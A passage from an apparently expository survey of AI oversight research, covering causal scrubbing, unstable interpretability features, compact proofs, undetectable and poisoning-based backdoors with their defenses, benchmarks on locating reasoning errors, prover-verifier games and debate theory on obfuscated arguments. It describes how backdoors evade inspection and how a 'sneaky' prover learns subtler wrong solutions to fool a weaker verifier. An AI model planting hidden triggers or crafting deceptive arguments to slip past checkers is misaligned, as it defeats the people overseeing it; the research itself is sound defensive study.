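4. Do the same for whatever feeds into the important parts, working backwards until every path reaches an input.
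5. Run the network on this patchwork, record its error, and average over many repetitions.

A score of 100% means the patchwork does as well as the untouched network, and 0% means its error is as large as the network's when the correct answers are shuffled among the inputs.

The team first tried the method on a small network that decides whether a string of brackets balances. They believed that three of its components were important and had more detailed claims about how each one worked. The explanation scored 88% or 84% when they tested part of the detail and 72% when they tested all of it. These runs combined activations from up to 51 inputs. The team also examined how a small language model continues repeated patterns. After seeing "AB", for example, it tends to predict B when A appears again. The simple explanation of this behaviour scored 35%, and letting information flow through several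 more paths raised the score to 86%.

In a later review beneath the post, co-author Buck Shlegeris described the project's main contribution as negative. He thought the explanations scored badly because they were bad, and Redwood Research stopped working on interpretability a few months later. He doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a network larger than a toy model. Another commenter replied that people had since used the test on very small models, and that an explanation of how one network does modular arithmetic had held up quite well.

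### How a false explanation passes

An explanation can score well and still be false, although a low score is evidence against it. Ignoring part of a network usually increases the measured error, but sometimes reduces it, because some parts hurt performance on the tested inputs. If an explanation overlooks both a useful part and a harmful one, the two effects can cancel and leave its score unchanged.

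Suppose a network should output a + b, where a and b are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. A third input, n, is also +1 or −1 and has nothing to do with the answer. But n reaches the output by two separate routes, so the network outputs a + b + n + n. It is always wrong by 2, so its average squared error is 4.

An explanation correctly says that the network uses a. It also makes two false claims: that b does not matter, and that the two copies of n are unrelated bits of noise. Causal scrubbing therefore takes b from one random input and each copy of n from a different one. Each false claim changes the average squared error:

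- Replacing b adds 2, because the replacement is wrong by 2 half the time and right the other half.
- Separating the copies of n removes 2, because they now cancel half the time.

The error is still 4, and the false explanation scores 100%. Ignoring b alone would have given 50%, and separating the copies of n alone would have given 150%.

The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* contains a more extreme case. A network has to guess a bit that it cannot compute. In easy rounds, a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Saying "I don't know" scores 0. The network guesses in easy rounds and passes in hard ones, which earns 0.25 points per round on average. Under a false explanation, the network gives the correct answer in hard rounds. Causal scrubbing then replaces half of the network's passes with easy-round guesses that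 match the correct answer, because the two are equivalent under that explanation. The average rises to about 2.6 points because the replacements add correct answers that the network could not have computed.

Causal scrubbing also cannot distinguish a detector of one property from a detector of another if the two properties always occur together in the test data.

A reader suggested comparing the scrubbed outputs with the network's real outputs instead of comparing average errors. This would expose the false account of a + b. The reply described a network with three parts, two of which compute the same function while the third subtracts it. An explanation could reproduce every output of this network while mentioning only one of the first two parts.

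The appendix proposes adding an opponent as a remedy and credits the idea largely to ARC. The opponent may add detail to an explanation, and causal scrubbing then makes only the swaps that both the original explanation and the addition permit. If the score changes considerably, the original left out something important. In the a + b example, the opponent would add that the two copies of n always agree. The score would then drop to 50%, showing that the explanation is missing something else as well.

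This remedy works only if the opponent can find the missing connection. *Causal scrubbing* suggests that no efficient method could reject every false explanation, since the task is "probably NP-hard", meaning at least as hard as a large family of puzzles with no known fast solution. It also leaves open how to combine two explanations that divide up the network's computation in incompatible ways. ARC had worked on essentially this problem without solving it.

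A false explanation of a neural network could become an obfuscated argument in the full sense if someone could see from the outputs that it was wrong, but nobody, including its author, could find the connection it left out. The Redwood Research cases don't go that far. When the simple account of pattern continuation scored 35%, the team relaxed its claims one after another and found much of what was missing. The language model had only two layers, though, so their success is little evidence of how hard the search would be in a large one.

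### Readings that change with the wording

For larger language models, researchers seldom have a complete explanation to test. They often train a second network to stand in for part of the model. One common type, the sparse autoencoder, represents the model's internal state as a short list of active "features". An automatic process then labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it. A safety auditor who reads the labels relies on machine-written descriptions of a second network that may not match the model.

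*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives an example of how such a reading can mislead. The strongest features for a request concern cultivating a pathogen, so an auditor would block the request. After a slight rewording that keeps the meaning, the strongest features concern workplace culture, and the same auditor would let the request through.

They tested models from five families with three degrees of rewording. They replaced one word with a dictionary synonym, replaced every content word before a target word, or had a language model rephrase the sentence. Each time, they compared the twenty strongest features before and after, and measured overlap as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. For the sparse autoencoder on GPT-2, an early language model, one synonym reduced the overlap to 0.27 in the worst layer, meaning the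 lists shared eight or nine features. Full rephrasing reduced it to 0.05, or about two shared features. For the most stable stand-in, a different type trained to imitate part of GPT-2's computation, the overlap fell to 0.70 and 0.38. A more thorough search for awkward wordings could lower all these figures.

Some of the change may reflect a real change in the underlying model's internal processing, because its next-word prediction also changed in 21% of the one-synonym cases. Ladner and Althoff therefore also used formal verification to set an upper limit on how far a stand-in's output can differ from what it is meant to reproduce, across a whole range of rewordings. They did this one layer at a time because current verifiers cannot handle the full model. On GPT-2, both the limit and the differences they found by direct search grew in later layers, so overestimation by the verifier cannot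 explain the whole increase.

Retraining the stand-in for one layer with such rewordings in mind lowered the limit by about 90% and made the stand-in match GPT-2 more accurately. Even then, only two or three of the top twenty features were guaranteed to survive a rewording. The researchers attributed this to the fragility of GPT-2 itself.

An auditor can easily expose this kind of illusion by rewording the request and looking again, so it is a much milder problem than an obfuscated argument. But the auditor then has two conflicting readings and no immediate way to tell which one to trust.

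Shlegeris suggested judging interpretability by whether it helps with some practical task. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, did this with explanations produced by AI agents. Their system looks for unexpected behaviour in language models, then explains it by editing the prompt and observing whether the behaviour changes. They tested other agents by having them predict the results of these experiments. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations predicted no better than agents that had only read the transcript, though the tools' readings may still have been accurate.

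Geiger and his co-authors (2025) brought causal scrubbing, sparse autoencoders and several other methods into one mathematical theory in which explanations can be more or less faithful. This makes the methods easier to compare. Researchers still need a way to establish how faithful a particular explanation is, and proof is the strictest one available.

### Proofs that use an explanation

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations to prove that a network reaches at least a certain accuracy. Causal scrubbing fills the unexplained parts of a network with random values from other inputs, whereas a proof must allow for the worst values those parts could take. In the a + b example, the false explanation would support only a guarantee that the squared error never exceeds 16, although it is always 4. This guarantee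 is weak but correct, and errors cannot cancel because anything the explanation leaves out can only weaken it further.

The team trained 151 small networks to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and report the largest. There are 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough to test them all. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of them. They all worked in much the same way. The network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, then copies whatever it attends to most.

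Someone who understands this doesn't need to run every input. For a network of this type, correct answers on certain simpler inputs, assuming the worst possible ordering of each, guarantee a correct answer on a more complicated one. The simpler inputs have the same largest and last numbers as the complicated one, and contain at most one other value. Even shorter proofs replace the network's table of attention values with a simple approximation and a limit on its error.

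| Method of proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use a simplified account of the network's parts | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The refinement in the last two rows shows how understanding the network can improve the proof. To save work, the proof finds the worst case for two parts of the network separately and adds the results. This is too pessimistic when both parts depend on the same number, because that number can take different values in the two calculations. If someone knows that the second part depends mostly on the shared number, they can move most of that part's effect into the first calculation, which doubles the guarantee for about the same amount of work.

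Gross and colleagues also obtained better guarantees when the explanation was more faithful. Among proofs of similar length that relied on the simplified attention table, the guaranteed accuracy was higher for networks whose real tables were closer to the simplification. A proof can therefore be used to grade an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents this method as suitable for any mechanistic explanation, however it was produced, and uses the guaranteed accuracy and the length of the proof to measure the explanation's accuracy and simplicity. The grader would not need to trust the explanation's author, which could be useful if AI systems write the explanations.

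The method is sound but not complete, in the sense used earlier for verifiers. No valid proof can guarantee an accuracy the network does not have, but a largely correct explanation can fail to give any useful guarantee. For example, the attention table is the product of several matrices. Approximating the finished table works well, but when the team approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst way, the estimated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one and the guarantee became trivial. They suspected that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't pile up. They suggested replacing worst-case limits with heuristic arguments like those of Christiano, Neyman and Xu, which would bring back the presumption of independence and its risks.

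The proof also guarantees only average accuracy. At 95.3%, it does not establish what the network does on about 790,000 of the possible inputs. Someone worried about rare, deliberate misbehaviour would need a different theorem.

Progress towards larger networks has been limited. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) says the main bottleneck is having to write a new proof by hand for each network and task. It describes how to derive a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features for many layers. The procedure works through the network layer by layer, each time multiplying the error carried over from the previous layer and adding a new error. For a complete story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the resulting guarantee was still empty, but the procedure did give meaningful limits within single layers of the type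 that processes each word separately.

Much of the error arises because several features affect the same neuron. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature at a neuron supplied on average 30% of the total feature strength. Penalising overlap during training raised this share to 80% but increased reconstruction error by 20%. *Interactions between crosscoder features* also reports earlier work on networks that had learned operations from group theory, where a more detailed explanation gave a tighter guarantee without a longer proof.

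### Hidden behaviour and the limits of inspection

An explanation can also fail because someone has built the network to resist inspection. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company secretly adds a backdoor, which lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by altering it very slightly. The bank can test the program on any number of ordinary applications without finding anything wrong.

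They proved two kinds of result. One applies to any model and relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Someone who can run both the original and the altered model, but cannot look inside them, cannot feasibly find a single input on which their outputs differ. Even someone who can ask for altered inputs of their choice cannot learn to make a new one.

The other result allows the inspector to see everything, including the weights and the training data, but covers only two simple kinds of network that rely on randomly chosen features. The company follows the normal training procedure except that it tampers with the random numbers. No efficient method can tell the altered network from a clean one. The proof for one kind of network assumes that a lattice problem used in cryptography is hard, and the proof for the other assumes that it is hard to find a faint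 pattern planted in random data. Goldwasser and colleagues did not prove that anyone can hide a backdoor this thoroughly in a modern language model.

Their theorems nevertheless rule out an inspection method that works on every network. They also affect attempts to certify that small changes to an input cannot fool a network. If someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in a training method that produces perfectly robust networks, then some network can be fooled on every input by a small change, yet no efficient test can distinguish it from a robust one.

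In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu asked whether a defender could at least catch the behaviour as it happens. In their game, an attacker changes a function's behaviour on one input, the trigger, and leaves it the same almost everywhere else. The defender tries to recognise the trigger when it arrives. The attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger, because otherwise no defence would be possible.

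If the defender has unlimited computing power, success depends essentially on how varied the possible functions are, as it does in learning an unknown function from examples. With limited computing power, defence is possible for every class of functions that can be learned efficiently, and for some that are harder to learn. The researchers showed that defence is strictly easier than learning for decision trees of moderate size. There is no efficient defence for circuits of moderate size in general, assuming a strong form of cryptographic scrambling is possible.

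These theorems make precise how a judge can fail to tell a flawed object from a sound one, and how rare the flaw can be. But they are about networks and functions rather than arguments. A backdoor also fails two of the conditions for an obfuscated argument, because the attacker knows where the flaw is and the bank has no other reason to think its program is wrong. A backdoor is therefore more like an unsuspected lie, and access to the attacker's knowledge would expose it immediately.

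A closer match could arise if an honest auditor, human or AI, examined the altered network and explained it as an ordinary one. Every part of the explanation that she could check would appear correct. If an absurd loan then came to light, she would know that her explanation had failed but might have no feasible way to find out where. The attacker could still tell her, whereas in the physics debates nobody could. Neither of these theorems is about the explanations an auditor might write.

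### Recovering or removing a backdoor

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) examines attackers who can install hidden behaviour in a model only through the labels on its training examples. The model can acquire the secret rule that identifies triggers only by learning it from those labels. A defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the rule too, so the attacker cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

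Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two secret rules of the same general form. When the rule depended on one hidden position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When the rule depended on a problem cryptographers believe is hard, both stayed at chance. The theorem does not contradict the earlier ones, because the attackers in those theorems tamper with the random numbers used in training or choose the function directly.

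The defender needs representative, correctly labelled examples of triggers, and Kaneko treats how to obtain them as a separate question. Examples might come from investigations after an attack or from people trying to provoke bad behaviour. An auditor who has the model's weights but no known trigger cannot use this method to discover that a backdoor exists.

Some defences do not require anyone to find the backdoor. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues considered adding random noise to each input to mask the attacker's small changes. This works if the defender knows roughly how large the changes are, but an attacker who knows what noise to expect can prepare changes that survive it. The defender could also continue training the model briefly in the hope of disrupting the backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues showed that backdoors based on digital signatures can survive this.

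Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, proved that a defender can sometimes reduce or remove the effect of an undetectable backdoor without looking at the model's code or weights. Their methods draw on random self-reducibility, which means that one can work out the answer to any particular question from the answers to random ones. For example, suppose the correct answer f(x) is a linear function of x. To find f(x), the defender chooses a random r, asks the model for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each question looks random on its own, so the attacker's prepared x never reaches the model. If the model is right on nearly all random inputs, the result is almost always right.

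The defence depends on a regularity in the correct answers, which the attacker cannot change. Many tasks have no known regularity of this kind. Nobody has an equation that connects the right decision on one loan application to the right decisions on random others, and the same is true of most open-ended questions people ask language models.

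## Detecting an error versus locating it: experiments from 2022

In the physics debates of 2019 and 2020, an honest debater could tell that an argument was wrong without being able to find the mistake. Researchers have since measured a similar gap in language models by comparing how often a model correctly rejects flawed work with how often it can point to the flaw. A model may miss the flaw because it lacks skill, in which case a better checker would find it in the same work, or because no practical checker could find it, as in an obfuscated argument. People could find nearly all the flaws in these experiments, so the results mostly concern skill.

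### Generation, discrimination and critique

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). The same models learned to judge whether a summary contained any flaw and to describe a flaw in words. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the criticism was that it should have mentioned that the setting was a video game. Each model learned all these tasks together, so a difference between its scores for judging and describing flaws could not come from pairing a strong judge with a weak critic.

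The team compared three quantities:

- **Generation:** the average quality of one answer from the model.
- **Discrimination:** the quality of the answer the model picks from two, using its own estimate of which is more likely to be flawed.
- **Critique:** the quality of the answer picked from two when the model criticises both and a person decides which criticisms are valid and how serious they are.

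One way to score a pick is to count how often it beats a single answer from the same model. Random picking wins 50% of the time, and perfect picking from two answers wins at most 75%, because half the time the better answer is the single answer itself, and that tie counts as half a win.

The critique gap is discrimination minus critique. A positive gap means that the model's bare verdicts lead to better picks than its written criticisms do. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found a positive gap for summaries, and it stayed about the same across five models of increasing capability. On artificial tasks with known answers, the gap was positive for 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle, and negative for six-digit addition and for RACE, a reading-comprehension test. It may have shrunk with model size on most of these tasks, but it grew on RACE. They concluded that the models had information about flaws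 that they could not or did not express, and called reducing the gap an important priority.

Even so, people who saw the criticisms found about 50% more flaws in summaries and found deliberately planted flaws 50% more often. Larger models were also better at criticising their own summaries, although their summaries were harder to fault. People found nothing to criticise in fewer than 15% of the weakest models' summaries, compared with over 30% of the best models'.

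Flaws that are impossible to locate could explain why the gap stays constant as models grow, but so could simpler causes. A 3-SAT puzzle asks for true-or-false values that satisfy every condition on a list. Anyone can find the flaw in a wrong solution by checking each condition until one fails, so the gap on that task must come from a lack of skill. For summaries, Saunders and colleagues suggested that a model might recognise the style of a writer whose summaries were often flawed, and so give the right verdict without detecting any particular flaw.

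In the gap measurements, each model also criticised its own answers, so the critic and the writer improved together. When the team varied them separately, larger critics gave more helpful criticisms of the same writer's summaries. This suggests that a better critic could have found many of the flaws the smaller critics missed.

### Finding the first wrong step

Later experiments have mostly used a simpler task, finding the first wrong step in a solution. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions written by Google's PaLM 2 for five tasks, including sorting words alphabetically and tracking objects as people swap them. In one solution, the model was sorting four words and dropped "hypochlorite" in the fourth step.

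People with no special training agreed almost perfectly on where the first mistake was in the four tasks they annotated. The best model, GPT-4, gave the exact location, or correctly reported that there was none, only 52.9% of the time. Asking models to reason at length about each step often made them less accurate, because every extra check was another chance to object to a correct step.

The team then gave PaLM 2 the location of its first mistake, and the model rewrote that step and continued from there. This corrected 18% to 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the task. Rewriting a randomly chosen step corrected only 5% to 22%, so most of the benefit came from knowing where the mistake was.

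A smaller model trained to find mistakes in four of the tasks usually did better on the fifth than the much larger PaLM 2 model without this training. Its best score was 38%, while simulations suggested that correction would require locating mistakes with about 60% to 70% accuracy. Humans could readily find these mistakes, and training helped a small model find them, which is strong evidence that the original failure came from a lack of skill.

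Knowing that an answer is wrong does not by itself reveal where the error is. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), models had trouble locating the errors in flawed solutions to mathematical word problems, even when they had a correct solution to compare against.

*ProcessBench* (2024) extended the question to harder mathematics with 3,400 solutions in which people had marked the first error, if there was one. Among solutions with correct final answers, the share containing a wrong step rose from 3.5% in the easiest of four problem sets to 51.8% in the hardest. Checking only the final answers would miss all of these errors. According to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the best openly available model in the original tests found errors about as well as GPT-4o but not as well as o1-mini, an OpenAI model trained for reasoning.

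Scores on this benchmark have since risen, even for small models. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026), Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, scored 72.3 out of 100 with a method that adjusts its internal activations. But the same model scored only 33.4 on a newer benchmark made from olympiad proofs, even though it could reason at length before answering.

### Olympiad proofs and newer checkers

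Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced that benchmark in *Hard2Verify*. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems. Mathematical experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions. A step counted as correct only if the solution also justified it properly.

The team scored each checker by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on correct work and its accuracy on flawed work. A checker that approves everything scores 0, and one that is 90% accurate on correct work but only 10% accurate on flawed work scores 18. The table compares scores for judging whole solutions with scores for naming the first wrong step. The last column uses the first step a checker rejected when it had to mark every step.

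| Checker | Is the whole solution correct? | First wrong step, asked directly | First wrong step, from marking every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.5 | 69.7 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 52.5 | 62.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 83.7 | 60.6 | 64.8 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 83.3 | 45.3 | 57.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.4 | 39.3 | 38.6 |

Detecting an error is clearly easier than locating it here, but the scoring exaggerates the difference because a checker gets credit for rejecting a flawed solution even if it objected to the wrong step. The last two columns also show that part of the shortfall depends on how the question is asked.

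A checker's effort and ability also matter. When gpt-oss-120B reasoned for longer, its score for marking individual steps rose from 61.5 to 74.6. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick attempts by gpt-oss-20B barely helped. The weakest checkers approved nearly every step. One mid-sized model accepted a general claim that Gemini had proved for only a single value, but a human expert caught the error.

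By 2026 smaller models from the leading developers could find most of these errors. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini found about 90% of the errors when it simply marked each step, a figure that does not count false alarms. A more elaborate checking method did no better on the olympiad proofs but found considerably more errors in longer, harder research papers. Because the proofs stayed the same, any improvement must come from better checkers or methods.

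*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) provides the clearest recent comparison between detecting errors and locating them. It scores the same responses twice. The first score covers only the verdict on a proof, while the second also requires the checker's reasons and the location it gives for the error to agree with expert notes. GPT-5.5 at very high reasoning effort rejected 73.3% of invalid proofs, but met the stricter standard on only 55.1%. The average drop across all the models was 12.3 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best overall score under the stricter standard, at 65.1.

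GPT-5.5 therefore rejected 18% of the invalid proofs without identifying the error the experts had found. It also rejected about 21% of the valid proofs, so many of its unsupported rejections of invalid proofs could be false alarms that happened to be right. The gap between the two scores does not show that the model detected errors it could not locate.

A checker can also be useful without locating errors, if it accepts only what it can confirm. Sun, Xu and colleagues presented such a system in *When Wrong Answers Look Right* at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Five AI agents with different roles examine a solution to a competition problem, first independently and then by exchanging arguments for up to five rounds. The system accepts the solution only if the agents find positive evidence for it, whereas in the early physics debates a failure to refute was enough.

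The test used 195 variants of 58 problems at the level of the major olympiads. Only 55.1% of the solutions that a single model accepted were correct, compared with 92.5% of those that the five agents accepted. Sun and colleagues attributed much of the improvement to the stricter rule and the different roles, not just to repeated checking. But accuracy counted by problem was only 59.8%, so the system was far better at avoiding false acceptances than at reaching the right verdict on everything. A rule like this could reject an obfuscated argument, but it would also reject any sound argument that the agents couldn't tell apart from it.

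### Writing solutions for a weaker checker

Another approach is to change how the author writes. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a strong model, the prover, to write solutions that a much weaker model, the verifier, could check. Both were versions of GPT-4. In the main experiments, the verifier had used about a thousandth as much computing power in training. The problems were grade-school mathematics with known answers, and training went in rounds:

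1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover receives an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". As a helpful prover, it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. As a sneaky prover, it earns reward for convincing solutions that are wrong.
3. The new solutions join the verifier's training examples, and the next round begins.

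The aim is a version of completeness and soundness, in which the verifier accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions and rejects every wrong solution that a similar model could write. Kirchner and colleagues could only approximate this because they trained against a limited range of attacks and could not test every possible sneaky prover.

In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover only to get the right answer, for comparison. It became more accurate, but it began solving each question in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they had on solutions from before the training. After several rounds of the game, people could check the helpful prover's solutions as accurately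 as the original ones, but its accuracy had improved only about half as much as that of the prover trained only for correctness, reaching about 60% rather than 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

The sneaky prover's errors became subtler over the rounds. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover calculated 5 × 9 as 36. In the third, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 to get Shawna's, then did the remaining arithmetic correctly and got 75. People's accuracy on sneaky solutions fell as training continued, although Kirchner and colleagues warned that this part of the human study had design flaws.

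Like obfuscated arguments, these solutions have one small flaw among mostly sound steps. But they are only a few lines long, and when GPT-4 scored them piece by piece, it still gave at least one piece a very low score. The people had trouble because they had only 45 seconds.

The verifier's size also mattered. Sneaky provers kept finding ways to fool a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size until the fourth round. After the initial round, they found no way to fool a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size, at least within the training time allowed. But a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poor training settings as the cause.

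They also suggested that one model could solve the problem and another could rewrite the solution for the checker. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried this with small models. Their translator earns reward for keeping the solver's answer. It also earns reward for presenting a right answer convincingly, and loses reward for presenting a wrong one particularly convincingly. The solver was right on 57.0% of test problems and the translated solutions on 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the older method. The translated solutions became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check them more easily. They noted that the older method may have done badly partly because its prover had no room to reason before writing its proof.

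Separating the two jobs avoids the loss of accuracy, but it can help only when the answer has an argument that the checker can follow. Grade-school problems nearly always have one. A translator would have no obvious way to shorten the enormous lay arguments that worried Barnes and Christiano. Both methods also need known answers for training, and these are hardest to get for the questions people most need help with.

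### Skill or intractability

Telling the two causes apart requires keeping the flawed arguments fixed while varying the checker's strength. *Hard2Verify* does this, and the results improve with stronger models and more reasoning. The prover-verifier game also varies the checker's strength, and adds an author who tries to hide the flaw. In both cases, the evidence favours the checker's limited skill as the cause.

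This is weak evidence about whether obfuscated arguments are common. A benchmark for locating errors needs an answer key, so it can include only errors that somebody has located. If a proof contained an error that the experts could not find, they would mark the proof as correct or leave it out. The solutions in *Hard2Verify* also differ from obfuscated arguments, which have a few flawed steps among many. The benchmark counts a step as wrong if it relies on an earlier mistake, so 780 of its 1,860 steps are wrong, and a typical solution has only about nine steps.

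A better experiment would start with questions whose answers the experimenters can establish independently, for example by a long computation. A model would earn reward for defending false answers in arguments of perhaps a thousand small steps, and lose it whenever a checker found the flaw. The experimenters would then freeze these arguments and mix them with two kinds of control:

- **Arguments with a planted slip.** The experimenters change one step of a sound argument, so a skilled checker should be able to find the error.
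- **Arguments about factoring.** The experimenters multiply two large secret primes and divide the possible range of factors into a thousand parts. Each step claims that one part contains no prime factor. The experimenters know which claim about the smaller factor is false, but as far as anyone knows, no checker could find it without factoring the number.

Checkers of increasing strength, with increasing amounts of time, would be told that each conclusion is false and asked to name the flawed step, so the experiment would test only whether they can locate an error. The model's own arguments wouldn't need an answer key, because each step is small enough to judge once a checker has named it. The model that wrote each argument would also get a reward for naming the flaw, to test whether it can locate it.

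Stronger checkers should find more of the planted slips. On the model's arguments, stronger checkers should also do better if the limit is skill, but if the arguments are obfuscated, even the strongest should do no better than guessing, as in the factoring arguments. To test the fourth condition for an obfuscated argument, the experiment would also need a separate group of judges, who had not learned which conclusions were false, to try to tell the model's arguments from sound ones of the same length and subject.

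A flat result would not prove that no feasible checker could succeed, since someone might later find a better method. The belief that factoring is hard is also unproven, but it is supported by decades of failed attempts by people who knew exactly what they were looking for. One experiment with a few models would be much weaker evidence, and it would become stronger only if new checkers kept failing on the same arguments.

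## Formal models of the problem in debate, 2023–2026

In a mathematical model, unlike in an experiment, researchers can specify what the debaters are able to work out and then prove what follows. The 2018 theorem assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power, but since 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras have developed models that limit the debaters' abilities. These models define exactly what it means to say that nobody can feasibly find the flaw.

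### Writing out the whole argument

The first model, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), treats human judgement as an oracle, complexity theory's term for a source that answers a question in one step. A task is a set of instructions that a program could follow if it could ask a person yes-or-no questions along the way. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post about the model, gives the example of reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Much of the work is mechanical, but someone has to judge whether each study has clear methodological flaws and should be left out. An AI system could predict an expert's answer for every study, but checking all the predictions would take the expert as long as answering the questions.

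In the simplest version of the debate, a person answers at most one question:

1. The first debater carries out the whole task and writes down every step, including the answer she expects a person to give to each question.
2. The second debater points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge examines that step, consulting a person if necessary. The first debater wins if the step is right, and the second wins if it is wrong.

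An honest second debater can find a false step by checking the steps in order, since it can also predict a person's answers. The human time needed is the same for a hundred steps as for a million. An honest debater also needs only slightly more computation than the task itself takes, even against an opponent that uses far more. The name "doubly-efficient" refers to these savings in human time and computation.

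People often disagree or are unsure, so the main theorem covers a version in which the first debater gives a probability for each answer. The debaters then jointly draw an answer with that probability, using a procedure neither can rig. If the second debater challenges a probability, the judge asks people the question several times to check whether the probability is about right. The team wrote this theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

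The debaters can't hide a flaw from each other here because they write out and examine the whole argument in steps a person could judge. This requirement is also the method's main drawback. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* compares it to requiring a programmer to document every part of a program so thoroughly that the documentation already answers any objection a reviewer might raise. The method doesn't help an expert whose argument becomes enormous when written in lay terms.

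*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) presents a counterpart to debate in which a single AI system proves to a verifier that it has carried out a task of this kind correctly. It extends computer science methods for checking work done by an untrusted computer.

### Questions that only the debaters can answer

In 2024, the researchers added a second oracle to represent what the debaters know and the judge doesn't. This oracle can answer every question a person can, and some a person can't. Anyone can expand any of its answers into steps a person could judge, but the expansion may be long.

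Suppose a debater solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and explaining any one of them to a person takes another 1,000. The full explanation has a million steps, but a two-stage debate needs only about 2,000. The debater writes out her 1,000 steps, her opponent picks one, she expands it into 1,000 smaller steps, and he picks one of those for the judge to check. More stages would save even more steps.

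The model allows obfuscation because the second oracle can also respond "I don't know". A dishonest debater can write 1,000 steps that all depend on questions the oracle can't answer, and claim an answer to each one. If exactly one claim is false, her opponent can't tell which one to challenge. To be sure of finding it, he would have to expand all 1,000 steps, which brings the total back to a million. The 2020 argument about the factors of a large number has this form and is easy to construct.

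This precisely states two of the four conditions for an obfuscated argument: few steps are flawed, and nobody can locate the flawed ones because the oracle that represents everything the debaters know returns no answer. The factoring example also satisfies the first condition. The fourth has no real counterpart in the model, because the judge looks only at the last step and never has to decide whether a whole argument resembles a sound one.

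### Test questions with a secret answer

As a remedy, the team first considered testing whether the dishonest debater could really answer the kind of question she relied on. In the factoring case, her opponent could multiply two primes of his own and ask a copy of her that had not seen the debate about the product's factors. If the copy claimed to know where the factors were not, he could move the debate to this new number, where he knew the answer and could expose a false claim. Cryptographers call such secret information a trapdoor.

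The method works only if the opponent can produce a question together with its answer, and the other debater can't tell that question from ones that come up naturally. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses hash functions to show that the first requirement can fail. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length that looks random. In one standard puzzle, the solver gets a piece of text and must find an addition to it that gives the hash a rare form, such as a long run of zeros. The opponent can't make a solved example of this puzzle without doing the same hard search as anyone else.

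A small change to the puzzle removes the difficulty. If the task is to find a text with a given hash, the opponent can choose any text, compute its hash, and set that hash as the target. Solved examples of several other well-known puzzles also depend on the freedom to choose the target.

The team also considered requiring that, whenever a question could come up in debate, its opposite could too. The opponent could then pick a map and a route at random and ask either whether there is a route of at most ten miles or whether there is one longer than ten miles, depending on which question the route answers. Finding the shortest route between two places is easy, but finding the longest one that visits no place twice is extremely hard in general, so debaters would face questions they could not be expected to solve.

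A reader raised the more basic objection that the fresh copy could reply "I don't know". That reply would count against the first debater only if the test question was no harder than the questions in her argument. In a response beneath the post, the team conceded this and said they didn't know how to formalise such a similarity between questions in a useful way.

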